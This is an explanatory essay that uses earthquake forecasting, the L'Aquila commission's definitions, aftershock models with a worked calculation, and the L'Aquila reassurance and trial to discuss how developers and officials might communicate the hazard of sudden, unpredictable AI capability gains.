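# Communicating the hazard of sudden AI capability gains that cannot be forecast

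## Prediction, forecast, alarm and reassurance

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes gain an ability abruptly. One version of a system fails a task almost every time, and the next version, or the same version after a few more weeks of training, succeeds almost every time. Some abilities gained this way would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid, and nobody can yet reliably predict when the next one will appear. The companies that build these systems and the officials who oversee them still have to tell the public something, so they must decide how to describe a sudden change that they know is possible but whose timing they don't know.

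Seismologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. The U.S. Geological Survey states that no one has ever predicted a major earthquake, and that it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. It publishes probabilities instead. Agencies in several countries now run forecasting systems, according to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*.

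Much of the vocabulary comes from *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), a report written after an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009. Less than a week before the earthquake, officials had tried to calm the town. The seismologist Thomas Jordan writes in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that many people had taken the reassurance as a flat statement that no large earthquake would come. After the earthquake, the Italian government appointed an international commission of ten scientists, chaired by Jordan. The commission's report strictly distinguishes kinds of statement that people run together in everyday speech.

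### Training, release, evaluation and elicitation

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, or more. During training, software feeds the model text, images or practice tasks, scores the output, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times over weeks or months. Engineers choose the data and the scoring but do not program the individual abilities, so a developer has to test its own model to find out what it can do.

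Release means giving people outside the company access to the model. The company may offer access through a website or a paid API, which it can shut off. It may instead publish the model's weights, which can't be recalled once others have copied them. Staff usually work with a model before its release, and some models never leave the company, so an ability can exist for some time before the public encounters it.

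An evaluation tests what a model can do, usually before release. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out an ability the model already has. A model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when testers let it run programs, keep notes and try again. When a model fails an evaluation, testers therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacks the ability or they have not found the way to draw it out.

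### Predictions and forecasts

People can check a statement about the future only if it names a definite event. For an earthquake, the statement must give a place, a period and a range of magnitude. For AI, it must give a particular model or group of models, a period, and a score on a named test under stated conditions.

Suppose a developer tests whether its models can seize control of a defended replica of a power company's control system. A pass is eight successes in ten unaided attempts, and the current model fails. "Our next model will pass this test by 30 June 2027" describes an event that will either happen or not, while "AI will soon threaten the grid" is too vague to check. Jordan and colleagues remark that many amateur earthquake predictions, and some professional ones, are vague in the same way, and that this makes them more likely to look right by chance.

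The commission defines a prediction as a statement that a specified event will or will not happen in a given place and period. A forecast gives a probability, greater than 0 and less than 1, that the event will happen. *Predicted odds For 'the Big One' as earthquakes hit California* (Edwards, 2026) reported two forecasts from an interview with the planetary scientist Liliane Burkhard after a magnitude 5 earthquake struck off Los Angeles on 28 November 2026. The USGS put the chance that a larger earthquake would follow at around 5 percent. A long-term forecast for southern California gave a 75 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the thirty years from 2014. In the invented AI case, "the next model will pass by 30 June" is a prediction, and "there is a 5 percent chance that the next model will pass by 30 June" is a forecast.

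Someone can predict that an event will occur in a stated period or that it will not. The first kind of prediction is an alarm. Chinese officials acted on one in February 1975, when a large population left its homes in the hours before the Haicheng earthquake. The evacuation probably saved many lives, but a later review of the documents, which Jordan and colleagues quote, called the prediction "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment, and good luck", and similar schemes have produced no comparable success. The USGS evidently does not count Haicheng as a successful prediction. An AI developer would be issuing an alarm if it told a regulator that the model now in training will pass the control-system test by the end of the month.

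An anti-alarm states that the event will not occur in the stated period, as in "No larger earthquake will follow this week" or "our next model will not be able to do this". It is a prediction and needs as much evidence as an alarm does, but people can easily make one without noticing because it doesn't sound like a claim.

These definitions allow two kinds of error. A false alarm, which statisticians call a type I error, is an alarm without an event, as when the developer warns the regulator and the model then fails the test. If the developer keeps quiet and the model passes, there is an event without an alarm, which is called a failure to predict, a miss, or a type II error.

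### Why "we cannot predict it" is no reassurance

Someone who says "we cannot predict it" is describing the limits of their own knowledge, and they would need further evidence to conclude that "it will not happen." A seismologist who cannot predict which week will bring a large earthquake cannot identify the safe weeks either. The same is true of a developer who cannot predict which training run will produce a new ability.

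Anti-alarms are usually right, but that record can be misleading. If the chance of a large earthquake is 1 percent in each of a hundred weeks, someone who says "not this week" every time will be right about 99 times without knowing any geology. To guard against this kind of success, Jordan and colleagues separate reliability, the agreement between stated probabilities and what then happens, from skill, the improvement over a simple reference method. In their example, an alarm that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy next year is almost certain to come true, because Italy has about sixteen of them a year, but it shows no skill. Similarly, a developer who has correctly declared ten models in a row incapable of some dangerous task may have relied only on the rarity of the ability.

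A short-term alarm could be justified by a diagnostic precursor, an observable signal that a particular event will very probably happen soon. Seismologists have looked for one in radon gas, groundwater levels, the slow deformation of rock, electrical and magnetic changes, and animal behaviour. By 1994 an international panel had examined 40 nominated precursors. It rejected 31, left four undecided for lack of data, and put five on a preliminary list. When the commission reviewed the literature again after the L'Aquila earthquake, it found no diagnostic precursors.

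It explains that weak candidate precursors are hard to dismiss because researchers often lack the data to estimate either error. They tend to publish the cases in which a signal came before an earthquake and seldom publish the earthquakes that came without one, so the rate of misses stays unknown. They also often neglect to record how the signal behaves in quiet times, which leaves the rate of false alarms unknown. An AI precursor would be a measurement that rises during training shortly before a model gains the ability in question, and seldom rises otherwise. A researcher who finds such a rise by looking back over a single training run would still need to find both rates.

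Small earthquakes sometimes precede a large one, but seismologists can identify them as foreshocks only in hindsight, because nothing physical distinguishes them from ordinary background activity. A lack of foreshocks is not reassuring either. Jordan and the seismologist Lucile Jones noted in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting: Some Thoughts on Why and How* (2010) that the earthquake that devastated Haiti in January 2010 struck with no reported precursor.

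### What an alarm leaves out

Even without a precursor, an agency can turn forecasts into alarms by issuing one whenever the probability rises above a chosen threshold. But the probability of a large earthquake over a few days is nearly always low, and no choice of threshold changes that.

According to Jordan and Jones, fewer than 10 percent of earthquakes worldwide are followed by a larger one within ten kilometres and three days, and fewer than half of large earthquakes have such a foreshock. An official who issued a three-day alarm after every earthquake would be wrong more than nine times in ten and would still miss more than half of the large ones.

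In an illustration from Jordan and colleagues, the chance of a large earthquake is 0.01 percent in ordinary times and 1 percent after a burst of small shocks. If 1,000 out of 100,000 three-day periods follow such a burst, about ten large earthquakes will occur in those 1,000 periods and about ten in the 99,000 quiet ones.

| Rule | Alarms | True alarms | False alarms | Earthquakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
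| Never cast an alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cast one after each burst of small shocks | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| Cast one in every period | 100,000 | 20 | 99,980 | 0 |

The middle rule uses all the available information, yet 99 percent of its alarms are false and it misses half the earthquakes. Its 990 false alarms amount to only about 1 percent of the periods without a large earthquake, but people who hear the alarms will find that 99 percent of them are false. If the forecasts are well calibrated, so that events given a 1 percent chance happen about 1 percent of the time, the share of alarms that come true cannot exceed the highest probability the forecasts reach. Jordan and Jones report that in nearly twenty years of official assessment, the three-day probability of a major earthquake on the southern San Andreas fault never reached 25 percent. No rule based on those assessments could therefore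 have produced alarms that came true more than a quarter of the time.

An alarm also conveys less information than the forecast it is based on. With a threshold of 1 percent, probabilities of 2 percent and 20 percent set off the same alarm, while probabilities of 0.9 percent and 0.001 percent set off none. People who have only the alarm cannot recover the forecast, so they cannot apply a threshold that suits their own circumstances. For this reason, the commission preferred to publish probabilities.

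A Californian case from March 2009, a few weeks before L'Aquila, shows the difference. After a swarm of more than fifty small earthquakes near Bombay Beach, at the southern end of the San Andreas fault, the state's expert council advised that the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days might have risen to between 1 and 5 percent, which was 100 to 500 times the long-term figure. No larger earthquake followed, so an alarm would have been false. An anti-alarm would have been correct, but it would have hidden from the public that the danger might have risen at least a hundredfold. The council's forecast allowed for either outcome, so one quiet week could not confirm or refute it. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

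### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the probability that a dangerous event of a given size occurs in a given period. Jordan and colleagues define seismic hazard a little differently, as a forecast of how strongly the ground will shake at a particular site, because engineers need to know what a building must withstand. Both definitions cover the event but not its victims. Risk is the expected harm, which depends on the hazard, exposure (who and what is in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed).

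Hazard and risk can change independently. The 75 percent chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in southern California is a hazard figure, and it would be the same if nobody lived there. In Haiti, scientists had measured the moving crust and expected an earthquake of about the size that came, but builders in and around Port-au-Prince had not designed for strong shaking, and the earthquake was one of the deadliest on record. In the invented AI case, the hazard is the probability that the next model passes the control-system test by 30 June. The risk also depends on how many people can use the model, how many power companies run control systems like the replica, and how quickly they could restore service after an attack. A developer that knows a good deal about the hazard may still know very little about the risk, because the power companies hold most of the facts needed to estimate it.

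### Chance and ignorance

Forecasters separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, whether too little data or a wrong idea of how the process works. *Flood risk assessments at different spatial scales* explains that more knowledge can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

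That rule works well enough, but new information can also change aleatory uncertainty, and sometimes increases it. When a burst of small shocks raises the chance of a large earthquake from 0.01 to 1 percent, the forecaster has learned something but is less certain of the outcome, because a prediction of no large earthquake is now more likely to be wrong.

Some uncertainty about whether an AI model will succeed at a task is due to chance. Software usually picks each word of a model's output partly at random, so the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeated attempts can be used to estimate the success rate, but not to predict with certainty whether the next attempt will succeed. For a model still in training, the uncertainty is mostly due to missing knowledge, because the developer knows what data and computing power are going in but has no well-tested theory of which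 abilities will result.

Ignorance is the more insidious problem because a precise number can hide it. In the 1980s the USGS studied a stretch of the San Andreas fault at Parkfield, in central California, that had produced six similar earthquakes since 1857. Assuming that such earthquakes recur about every 22 years, with moderate variation, the USGS calculated with 95 percent confidence that the next would come before January 1993, but it came in 2004. One miss could be bad luck, but Jordan and colleagues report that experiments in Japan and Turkey that also relied on regular recurrence missed their windows too, which suggests that the assumption was at fault. The 95 percent figure accounted for chance within the model but not for the possibility that the model was wrong.

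Such mistakes are easy to make with earthquake records. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* notes that geological processes unfold over millennia, while detailed observations cover a few decades. The commission recommends estimating how uncertain the probability itself is by running several rival models and weighting each by its past performance or, where data are scarce, by expert opinion.

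How much the spread matters depends on the case. For earthquakes in central Italy, *The epistemic and aleatory uncertainties of the ETAS-type models* found that the aleatory uncertainty was much larger than the epistemic. To measure the aleatory part, the researchers simulated each day 10,000 times using the best-fitting version of a standard model in which earthquakes trigger further earthquakes. The results varied widely, largely because any medium or large shock in a simulation sharply increased the number of shocks that followed. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, so it does not account for the possibility that the whole family is wrong.

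The flood study uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for whatever an analysis omits altogether. It describes this as arguably a kind of epistemic uncertainty, but one that is much harder to include in a formal calculation. An AI developer faces it whenever a model gains a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

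## How a changing earthquake probability is calculated, tested and published

Nearly all current methods for calculating earthquake probabilities over days or weeks start from the observation that earthquakes cluster. An earthquake raises the chance of more earthquakes nearby, and this increase fades with time.

### Three scaling laws

Seismologists describe this clustering with three laws, which they found by counting earthquakes, not by deriving them from the physics of rock. The Gutenberg-Richter law relates the number of earthquakes to their size. If $N$ is the number of earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more that a region produces over a long period, then

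$$\log_{10} N = A - bM$$

where $A$ reflects how active the region is and $b$ is usually close to 1. With $b = 1$, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, so an active fault system produces about 10,000 shocks of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. Forecasters can therefore estimate the rate of large earthquakes, which are too rare to count, from small ones, which are plentiful. The law must break down at some upper magnitude because fault systems are finite, and Jordan and colleagues warn that this limit is hard to estimate.

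Under the Utsu law, the number of aftershocks an earthquake triggers grows exponentially with its magnitude. In the Californian formula used below, an earthquake one magnitude unit larger triggers about eight times as many.

Under the Omori law, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock. Jones and Reasenberg (1996), in *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California*, give a rule of thumb that the second day brings about half as many aftershocks as the first, and the tenth day about a tenth as many. They stress that this pattern holds only for aftershocks as a group, while the time, place and size of each one are random.

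None of the three laws identifies which small shocks will be followed by a large one. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) describes the standard model, in which the size of each triggered earthquake is drawn at random from the Gutenberg-Richter distribution, regardless of what came before. A burst of small shocks leads to more draws than usual, which raises the chance that at least one will be large, but the chance for each draw stays the same.

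### The ETAS model

Aftershocks can trigger aftershocks of their own, which can trigger more. The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, which Ogata introduced in 1988, combines the three laws to follow such cascades. It applies the same rules to every earthquake, so any of them can trigger a larger one. A common version, which appears in *Integrating b-Value and Background Seismicity Rate for Spatial Earthquake Forecasting* (2026), can be written as

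$$\lambda(t,s) = \mu(s) + \sum_i n_i\, g(t-t_i)\, f_i(s)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\lambda(t,s)$ | expected number of earthquakes per unit of time and area at time $t$ and place $s$, given all earlier earthquakes |
| $\mu(s)$ | background rate: earthquakes that no earlier one triggered |
| $i$ | a label for each earlier earthquake, with time $t_i$ and magnitude $M_i$ |
| $M_c$ | the smallest magnitude that the catalogue records completely |
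| $n_i = K_0\,e^{\alpha(M_i-M_c)}$ | average number of direct aftershocks of earthquake $i$ (the Utsu law), with constants $K_0$ and $\alpha$ |
| $g(t) = \frac{p-1}{c}\left(1+\frac{t}{c}\right)^{-p}$ | how those aftershocks spread out over time (the Omori law), with constants $c$ and $p$ |
| $f_i(s)$ | how they spread out over the area around earthquake $i$ |

The rate at any place is a steady background plus a contribution from every earlier earthquake, which is greatest near that earthquake and just after it. This formula gives the rate of all earthquakes above $M_c$. To find the rate for magnitude $M$ or more, a forecaster multiplies it by $10^{-b(M-M_c)}$, the fraction of those earthquakes that reach $M$ under the Gutenberg-Richter law.

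Seismologists choose the model constants that make the recorded sequence of earthquakes most probable. A computer can then use the model to simulate thousands of random continuations of that sequence, and the forecast probability is the share of simulations that contain a large earthquake.

ETAS is still well regarded. In a 2024 *Eos* article, Leila Mizrahi of the Swiss Seismological Service described a survey in which forecasting experts from around the world hesitated to endorse particular models but considered ETAS a good default. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) still compares its new machine-learning model with ETAS in individual regions. For the worldwide comparison it uses a simpler formula, because ETAS has no standard global calibration.

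### A worked example: the week before L'Aquila

Paul Reasenberg and Lucile Jones published that simpler formula in 1989, and Reasenberg (1994), in *Computer Programs ASPAR, GSAS and ENAS and APROB*, reprints it. It attributes every aftershock to a single mainshock and leaves out location:

$$\lambda(t,M) = 10^{\,a+b(M_m-M)}\,(t+c)^{-p}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the expected daily number of earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or more, $t$ days after a mainshock of magnitude $M_m$. The constant $a$ sets how many aftershocks the sequence produces, and $b$, $c$ and $p$ have the same meanings as before. Reasenberg and Jones fitted the formula to 62 Californian sequences from 1933 to 1987 and used the median values to define a "generic" sequence: $a = -1.67$, $b = 0.91$, $c = 0.05$ days and $p = 1.08$.

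On 30 March 2009 a shock of magnitude 4.1 struck near L'Aquila, the largest of the sequence up to then. Suppose that a forecaster had asked at once for the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more, the size of the one that came on 6 April, within seven days. The part of the formula that depends on magnitude gives

$$10^{-1.67+0.91\times(4.1-6.3)} = 10^{-3.67} \approx 0.00021$$

The other part describes the decay, and the forecaster adds it up over the week:

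$$\int_0^7 (t+0.05)^{-1.08}\,dt = \frac{0.05^{-0.08}-7.05^{-0.08}}{0.08} \approx 5.2$$

Multiplying the two gives an expected number of about 0.0011 earthquakes. The probability of at least one is $1-e^{-0.0011}$, which is also about 0.0011 (0.11 percent, or roughly one chance in 900).

The forecaster judges how unusual this was by comparing it with a long-term average. Jordan and colleagues report that the more active faults of the Abruzzo region, around L'Aquila, produce a large earthquake every 500 to 2,000 years. If such an earthquake strikes locally once in 500 years on average, the chance in an ordinary week is about 0.004 percent, or one in 26,000. The probability gain, the current probability divided by the long-term average, is then roughly 30.

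The probability of a large earthquake that week had risen about thirtyfold, but the odds were still about 900 to 1 against one. Both statements are correct, and either could mislead someone who heard it alone. The thirtyfold gain also depends more on the forecaster's assumptions than the weekly probability does. If the forecaster assumes 2,000 years between large earthquakes instead of 500, the gain rises to about 115, while the probability for the week stays at 0.11 percent.

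Two thirds of the week's probability falls on the first day. By the seventh day, when the earthquake came, the probability contributed by the magnitude 4.1 shock had fallen to about 0.003 percent per day, about five times the ordinary daily chance. The formula leaves out the magnitude 3.9 and 3.5 shocks that struck in the last few hours before the earthquake, but ETAS would have included them.

The 0.11 percent figure is uncertain by a factor of several. Its constants come from California, and the USGS cautions that the method may perform poorly for swarms of similar-sized shocks. The calculation also mixes two magnitude scales, because the 4.1 is a local magnitude and the 6.3 is a moment magnitude. The L'Aquila earthquake measured 5.9 on the local scale, and using that value raises the probability to about 0.26 percent.

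The generic constants may also be too high. In 1989 Reasenberg and Jones supported their formula by noting that it gave a 4.9 percent chance of an equal or larger earthquake within a week, close to the 5.6 percent observed in southern California. But the 4.9 percent came from a table that Reasenberg later told readers not to use, because a programming error had corrupted it. The formula gives about 10 percent. *Updated California aftershock parameters* (2018) refitted the constants to sequences since 1980 and found fewer aftershocks on average than the 1989 constants imply.

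Other methods give different numbers for the same earthquake. According to Jordan and colleagues, ETAS calculations made afterwards put the gain on the day before the earthquake at 5 to 25 for an area of about 3,600 square kilometres. The gain was about 100 for the 100 square kilometres around the foreshocks, because this smaller area has a lower long-term probability but still contains most of the triggered activity. A Californian method based on past foreshock statistics gives a probability of about 0.8 percent over three days. These estimates differ by nearly a factor of ten, but all of them put the probability below 1 percent. The commission called such gains "nominal" because hardly anyone had validated them.

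### Testing the forecasts

Testers cannot tell from one earthquake whether a forecast of 0.11 percent was right, so they need many forecasts and outcomes to measure reliability and skill. The measured skill depends on the reference method. An aftershock model will seem impressively skillful when compared with the assumption that earthquakes strike at random times, because almost any model that accounts for aftershocks beats that assumption.

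It is easy to fit a model to past earthquakes, so seismologists put most weight on prospective tests, which use only earthquakes that occur after the forecast is fixed. These tests used to be rare because few research groups had the money or patience for them and many kept adjusting their models during the test.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international partnership that grew out of a Californian project begun in 2006, tests forecasts independently of the researchers who make them. Before an experiment starts, CSEP fixes the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scoring rules. Researchers submit their models, preferably as working code, and may not change them afterwards. A testing centre runs and scores the models, and anyone who repeats the experiment should get the same result. In Italy, researchers entered 19 models in a five-year experiment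 that started on 1 January 2010, and three in another that issued three-month forecasts (Taroni and colleagues, 2018).

The main drawback is that testing how well models anticipate large earthquakes could take decades. In Italy, for example, the long-term forecast gives about a 15 percent chance per year of a magnitude 6 earthquake anywhere in the country.

Earthquakes in central Italy severely tested the official Italian forecasting system in 2016. On 24 August, a magnitude 6.0 earthquake between Amatrice and Norcia killed almost 300 people, according to *Robust seismicity forecasting based on Bayesian parameter estimation*. Shocks of magnitude 5.4 and 5.9 followed near Visso on 26 October, and four days later a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, the largest in Italy since 1980, struck near Norcia. The sequence flared up several times rather than fading smoothly as the Omori law would suggest. Marzocchi,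 Taroni and Falcone (2017), in *Earthquake forecasting during the complex Amatrice-Norcia seismic sequence*, found that the system had nonetheless issued reliable and skilful forecasts of the sequence's largest earthquakes.

The system did less well in a longer test. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy*, Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues (2023) examined 3,407 weekly forecasts issued in real time between January 2013 and May 2020, each covering 8,993 small cells of the map. They found that the system had forecast too few earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, mainly during the 2016 sequence, and they attribute this to small earthquakes missing from the data. In the hours after a large shock, so many earthquakes overlap on the recordings that the network misses many small ones, and a model that relies on the recorded shocks then underestimates what will follow.

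When the researchers left out the first day after each of the six largest shocks, the totals agreed with the forecasts. That supports their explanation, but aftershocks are most frequent on the first day, so people living among damaged buildings would be using the forecasts at their least accurate.

The method depends heavily on earlier shocks, as results from two towns show. The forecasts for the cell containing Norcia were too low until the researchers left out the days after two large shocks. Those for Amatrice passed the test without this correction because little strong activity had come before its earthquake to disturb the data. The scarcity of earlier shocks also gave the models little basis for raising the probability there in advance.

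Spassiani and colleagues also turned the forecasts into alarms to test how well they separated dangerous places and weeks from safe ones. At one low threshold, the alarms covered 24 percent of all combinations of cell and week, and captured 95 percent of those with an earthquake. The same number of random alarms would have captured about a quarter as many, though part of the advantage comes from knowing where in Italy earthquakes are common, which a fixed map would also show. Only about one alarm in 4,300 coincided with an earthquake.

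### What the commission recommended

The commission released its recommendations in October 2009, six months after the earthquake. It asked Italy's Department of Civil Protection to inform the public about the seismic situation continuously, in quiet times as well as crises, using probabilities. People who see the probabilities regularly learn how much they normally vary before they have to interpret a rise during a crisis. Regular statements also leave less room for rumours and amateur predictions. If an agency speaks only when it is worried, people will take each statement almost as an alarm and its silence almost as an assurance that no earthquake is coming.

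The commission also recommended an independent panel of experts that would report directly to the head of the department. The panel would meet regularly, evaluate forecasting methods and interpret their output. It would also assess predictions from outsiders, which otherwise tend to reach the authorities through the press. Under the commission's scheme, scientists estimate the hazard and civil authorities decide how to respond, following protocols that specify in advance which actions to take at each probability.

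The commission wanted every model in official use to show reliability and skill, first against past data and then in continuous prospective tests. It gave priority to aftershock forecasting, the best-established kind. It also asked for short-term forecasts to agree with long-term ones. This is difficult because many long-term models lower the probability of an earthquake for a while on a fault that has just ruptured, since the strain has been released, while short-term models raise it, since one earthquake triggers others. An agency that publishes both may have to explain why two official probabilities moved in opposite directions.

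### How three countries publish

Few countries have such systems. Mizrahi's article in *Eos* compares those of Italy, New Zealand and the United States, which differ in their models, how they have been tested and how they present the results.

Italy comes closest to the commission's idea of continuous forecasting. Every midnight, and again after each shock of magnitude 3.5 or more, a computer at the national geophysics institute in Rome calculates the probability of earthquakes over the next week for the whole country except Sardinia and the area around Etna. It uses a weighted combination of three models, one of them a version of ETAS. Marzocchi, Lombardi and Casarotti, who presented the system in *The Establishment of an Operational Earthquake Forecasting System in Italy* (2014), believed it was the first in the world to satisfy the commission's guidelines fully. They thought that communicating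 the results to the population was probably the most sensitive issue, and they planned trials in a few areas.

Nine years later, Italy was calculating forecasts continuously, as the commission wanted, but the public still had no access to them. Spassiani and colleagues report that since 2015 only the government's Major Risks Commission has received the forecasts, in a report every four months and in daily reports during important earthquake sequences or on request. They attribute the delay mainly to Italy's legal system, which leaves scientists' responsibilities unclear. That is a serious matter there since the L'Aquila trial.

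New Zealand and the United States, by contrast, produce forecasts for particular earthquake sequences and have no regular national forecast like Italy's weekly one. The three countries' formats include interactive maps, tables of probabilities, and descriptions of more and less likely scenarios. The USGS bases its aftershock forecasts on the Reasenberg-Jones formula with constants that vary by type of region, and it attaches large uncertainties to them until a sequence has produced enough data of its own.

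Since 1991, California has had a protocol for the southern San Andreas fault that sorts the three-day probability of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more into four levels: D from 0.1 to 1 percent, C from 1 to 5 percent, B from 5 to 25 percent, and A above 25 percent. By 2011, according to Jordan and colleagues, the state's experts had issued about ten level C alerts, and the probability had passed 5 percent twice. They posted no formal alerts at level D. If L'Aquila had used the same scale for its own large earthquakes, the worked example's three-day probability of about 0.095 percent would have been just below level D and the foreshock method's 0.8 percent would have been within it, so neither would have led to an alert.

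The commission found the Californian procedure unwieldy because experts had to arrange a meeting or a call before anyone could issue a statement. In March 2009 the council met within four hours of the largest shock near Bombay Beach, but its advice took a full day to reach the state's field offices. If the extra danger declined as the Omori law describes, most of it had passed by then.

### Should preparedness change from week to week?

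Some seismologists think that agencies should not publish short-term forecasts. Kelin Wang and Garry Rogers argued in 2014 that earthquake preparedness should not fluctuate on a daily or weekly basis. They have a good case, because nobody can strengthen a house in a week, and a family that secures its shelves only when the probability rises will be unprepared for the many large earthquakes that strike without foreshocks. The commission considered strict building codes and strengthening old buildings the most effective protection, and both depend on long-term forecasts. It also conceded that nobody had convincingly shown what short-term forecasts add.

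Other critics want officials to wait for proof that the models can anticipate large earthquakes before relying on them. The Italian tests provide only partial evidence, because most of the earthquakes in them were moderate and the largest came from a single sequence.

In a 2014 editorial, Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues replied to critics who called operational earthquake forecasting ineffective, distracting and dangerous, the Los Alamos Daily Post reported in *NIST: Experts Defend Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. They presented forecasting as one part of a wider effort to reduce risk. Some feared that forecasts would cause panic, or that people would tire of them and stop reacting. Jordan and his colleagues replied that critics underestimate the public's ability to recognise authoritative sources and make sensible decisions. Jordan added that earthquake probabilities can change by a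 factor of 100 or more, and that people deserve all the information seismology can provide. He and his co-authors admitted that the uncertainties are hard to communicate, but concluded that "not communicating is hardly an option."

The two sides disagree less than it seems. An agency can publish a probability that changes every week without asking anyone to act differently, and a resident who has already secured the house may reasonably ignore most of the changes. Publication also would not conflict with the stronger building codes that the critics want, unless forecasting took money or attention away from those codes.

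Aftershocks are the clearest case for forecasts that change quickly. Reasenberg reports that after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, businesses and individuals used the USGS forecasts to decide when to go back into damaged buildings. Waiting a few days made a real difference, because a model fitted to the Loma Prieta sequence gives about a 70 percent chance of at least one aftershock of magnitude 5 or more in the first week, but about 11 percent in the week beginning on the eighth day after the earthquake.

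The case is weaker before a large earthquake, when the probability may be one in a thousand and nobody knows whether the large one will come. The argument that people deserve the information still applies, but whether the information would save lives depends on whether any precautions cost little enough to be worth taking at such odds. In 2011 the commission noted that nobody had systematically studied the costs and benefits of such precautions, in Italy or anywhere else.

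## The L'Aquila reassurance and the court cases that followed

For generations, families in L'Aquila had taken the easy precaution of going outdoors for a few hours after a strong shock, and in March 2009 many were spending whole nights in their cars. The main question in the criminal trials after the earthquake was whether officials had persuaded them to stop.

### From the swarm to the earthquake

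Accounts disagree about when the swarm of small earthquakes began. Jordan's commission dates the rise in activity to January 2009, the prosecutors' indictment dates it to December 2008, and *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) dates the start to October 2008. In March 2009, more than a hundred shocks struck near the city. Walls cracked, and officials often closed schools as a precaution.

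Meanwhile, Giampaolo Giuliani, a retired technician from Italy's National Institute of Nuclear Physics, was warning that a destructive earthquake was coming. He measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, and believed that high readings along a fault gave a few hours' notice of an earthquake. His warnings spread by word of mouth and on social media, and the Department of Civil Protection took legal action against him for spreading false alarms. Jordan's commission later found that at least two of his specific predictions were false alarms, and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the 6 April earthquake.

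On the morning of 30 March, the region's civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 shock struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national department, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection, and told her in coarse terms that her staff must never write such a thing about earthquakes. In the same call, he said he would send the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila, and that this would be "more of a media move". They would say that a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because the shocks released energy and the big one would therefore never come.

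His energy argument is wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,800 shocks of magnitude 4 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. A hundred of them would release less than 4 percent of that energy. Earthquakes also cluster, so a large shock is more likely after small ones.

The experts met at the regional government's headquarters at 6.30 pm on 31 March and finished within about an hour. They met under the name of the Major Risks Commission, the scientific body that advises the department. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist, nominally chaired the meeting. The geophysicists Enzo Boschi, Claudio Eva and Giulio Selvaggi and the earthquake engineers Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce also took part. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy and a hydraulic engineer by training, opened the discussion. Stati, the mayor Massimo Cialente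 and other local officials listened. The department had told the press that the aim was to give citizens all the information scientists had about the recent shocks.

De Bernardinis had already given the public an answer a few minutes before the meeting, when he spoke to a local television station outside the building. The judge established this order in his written reasons, the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), from a press officer's testimony and from De Bernardinis's remark on camera that the scientists would now assess the swarm.

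In the interview he called the swarm normal for the area and asked people to stay attentive without being anxious. He then said there was no danger, and that the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because energy was discharging continuously. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine in the meantime, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. The station broadcast the interview that evening, after the meeting had ended, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' conclusion.

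Two more shocks hit the city on the night of 5 April, at 11 pm and 1 am, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (*Shock after L'Aquila quake civil ruling 'blames victims'*, 2022). The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 am.

### What the experts said and what the town heard

Two versions of the minutes exist. Lorella Salvatori, a geologist employed by the department, took notes during the meeting and typed them up the next day. Dolce prepared the official minutes, which the experts signed on the afternoon of 6 April, after the earthquake had destroyed much of L'Aquila. *Scientist Citizens* (Pietrucci and Ceccarelli, 2019), a study of the trial transcripts, points out that the official version omits a question from Barberi that Salvatori had recorded. Barberi said he had heard Bertolaso claim that frequent shocks discharge energy and make a strong one less likely, and he asked his colleagues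 what they could say about it.

Nobody answered Barberi directly. Eva replied that no one could say there would be no earthquakes, which contradicts Bertolaso's conclusion but does not address his theory. At the trial, Eva called the theory scientifically flawed, Selvaggi testified that hearing it would have made him jump in his chair, and Barberi said that if he had asked the question, he had meant it a little ironically. Stati, who had no scientific training, missed the irony. She remembered one of the experts putting the theory forward and nobody objecting. Nobody objected either when, at the end of the meeting, she thanked the experts for an assessment that would allow her to reassure the population.

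The remarks that witnesses attributed to the participants range from careful to indefensible:

| Speaker and occasion | Remark | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Eva, in the meeting | L'Aquila is in a seismic zone, so nobody can say that there will be no earthquakes | Refusal to give an anti-alarm |
| Boschi, in the meeting | A shock like the great one of 1703 is improbable in the short term, though he could not exclude it absolutely | Forecast in words |
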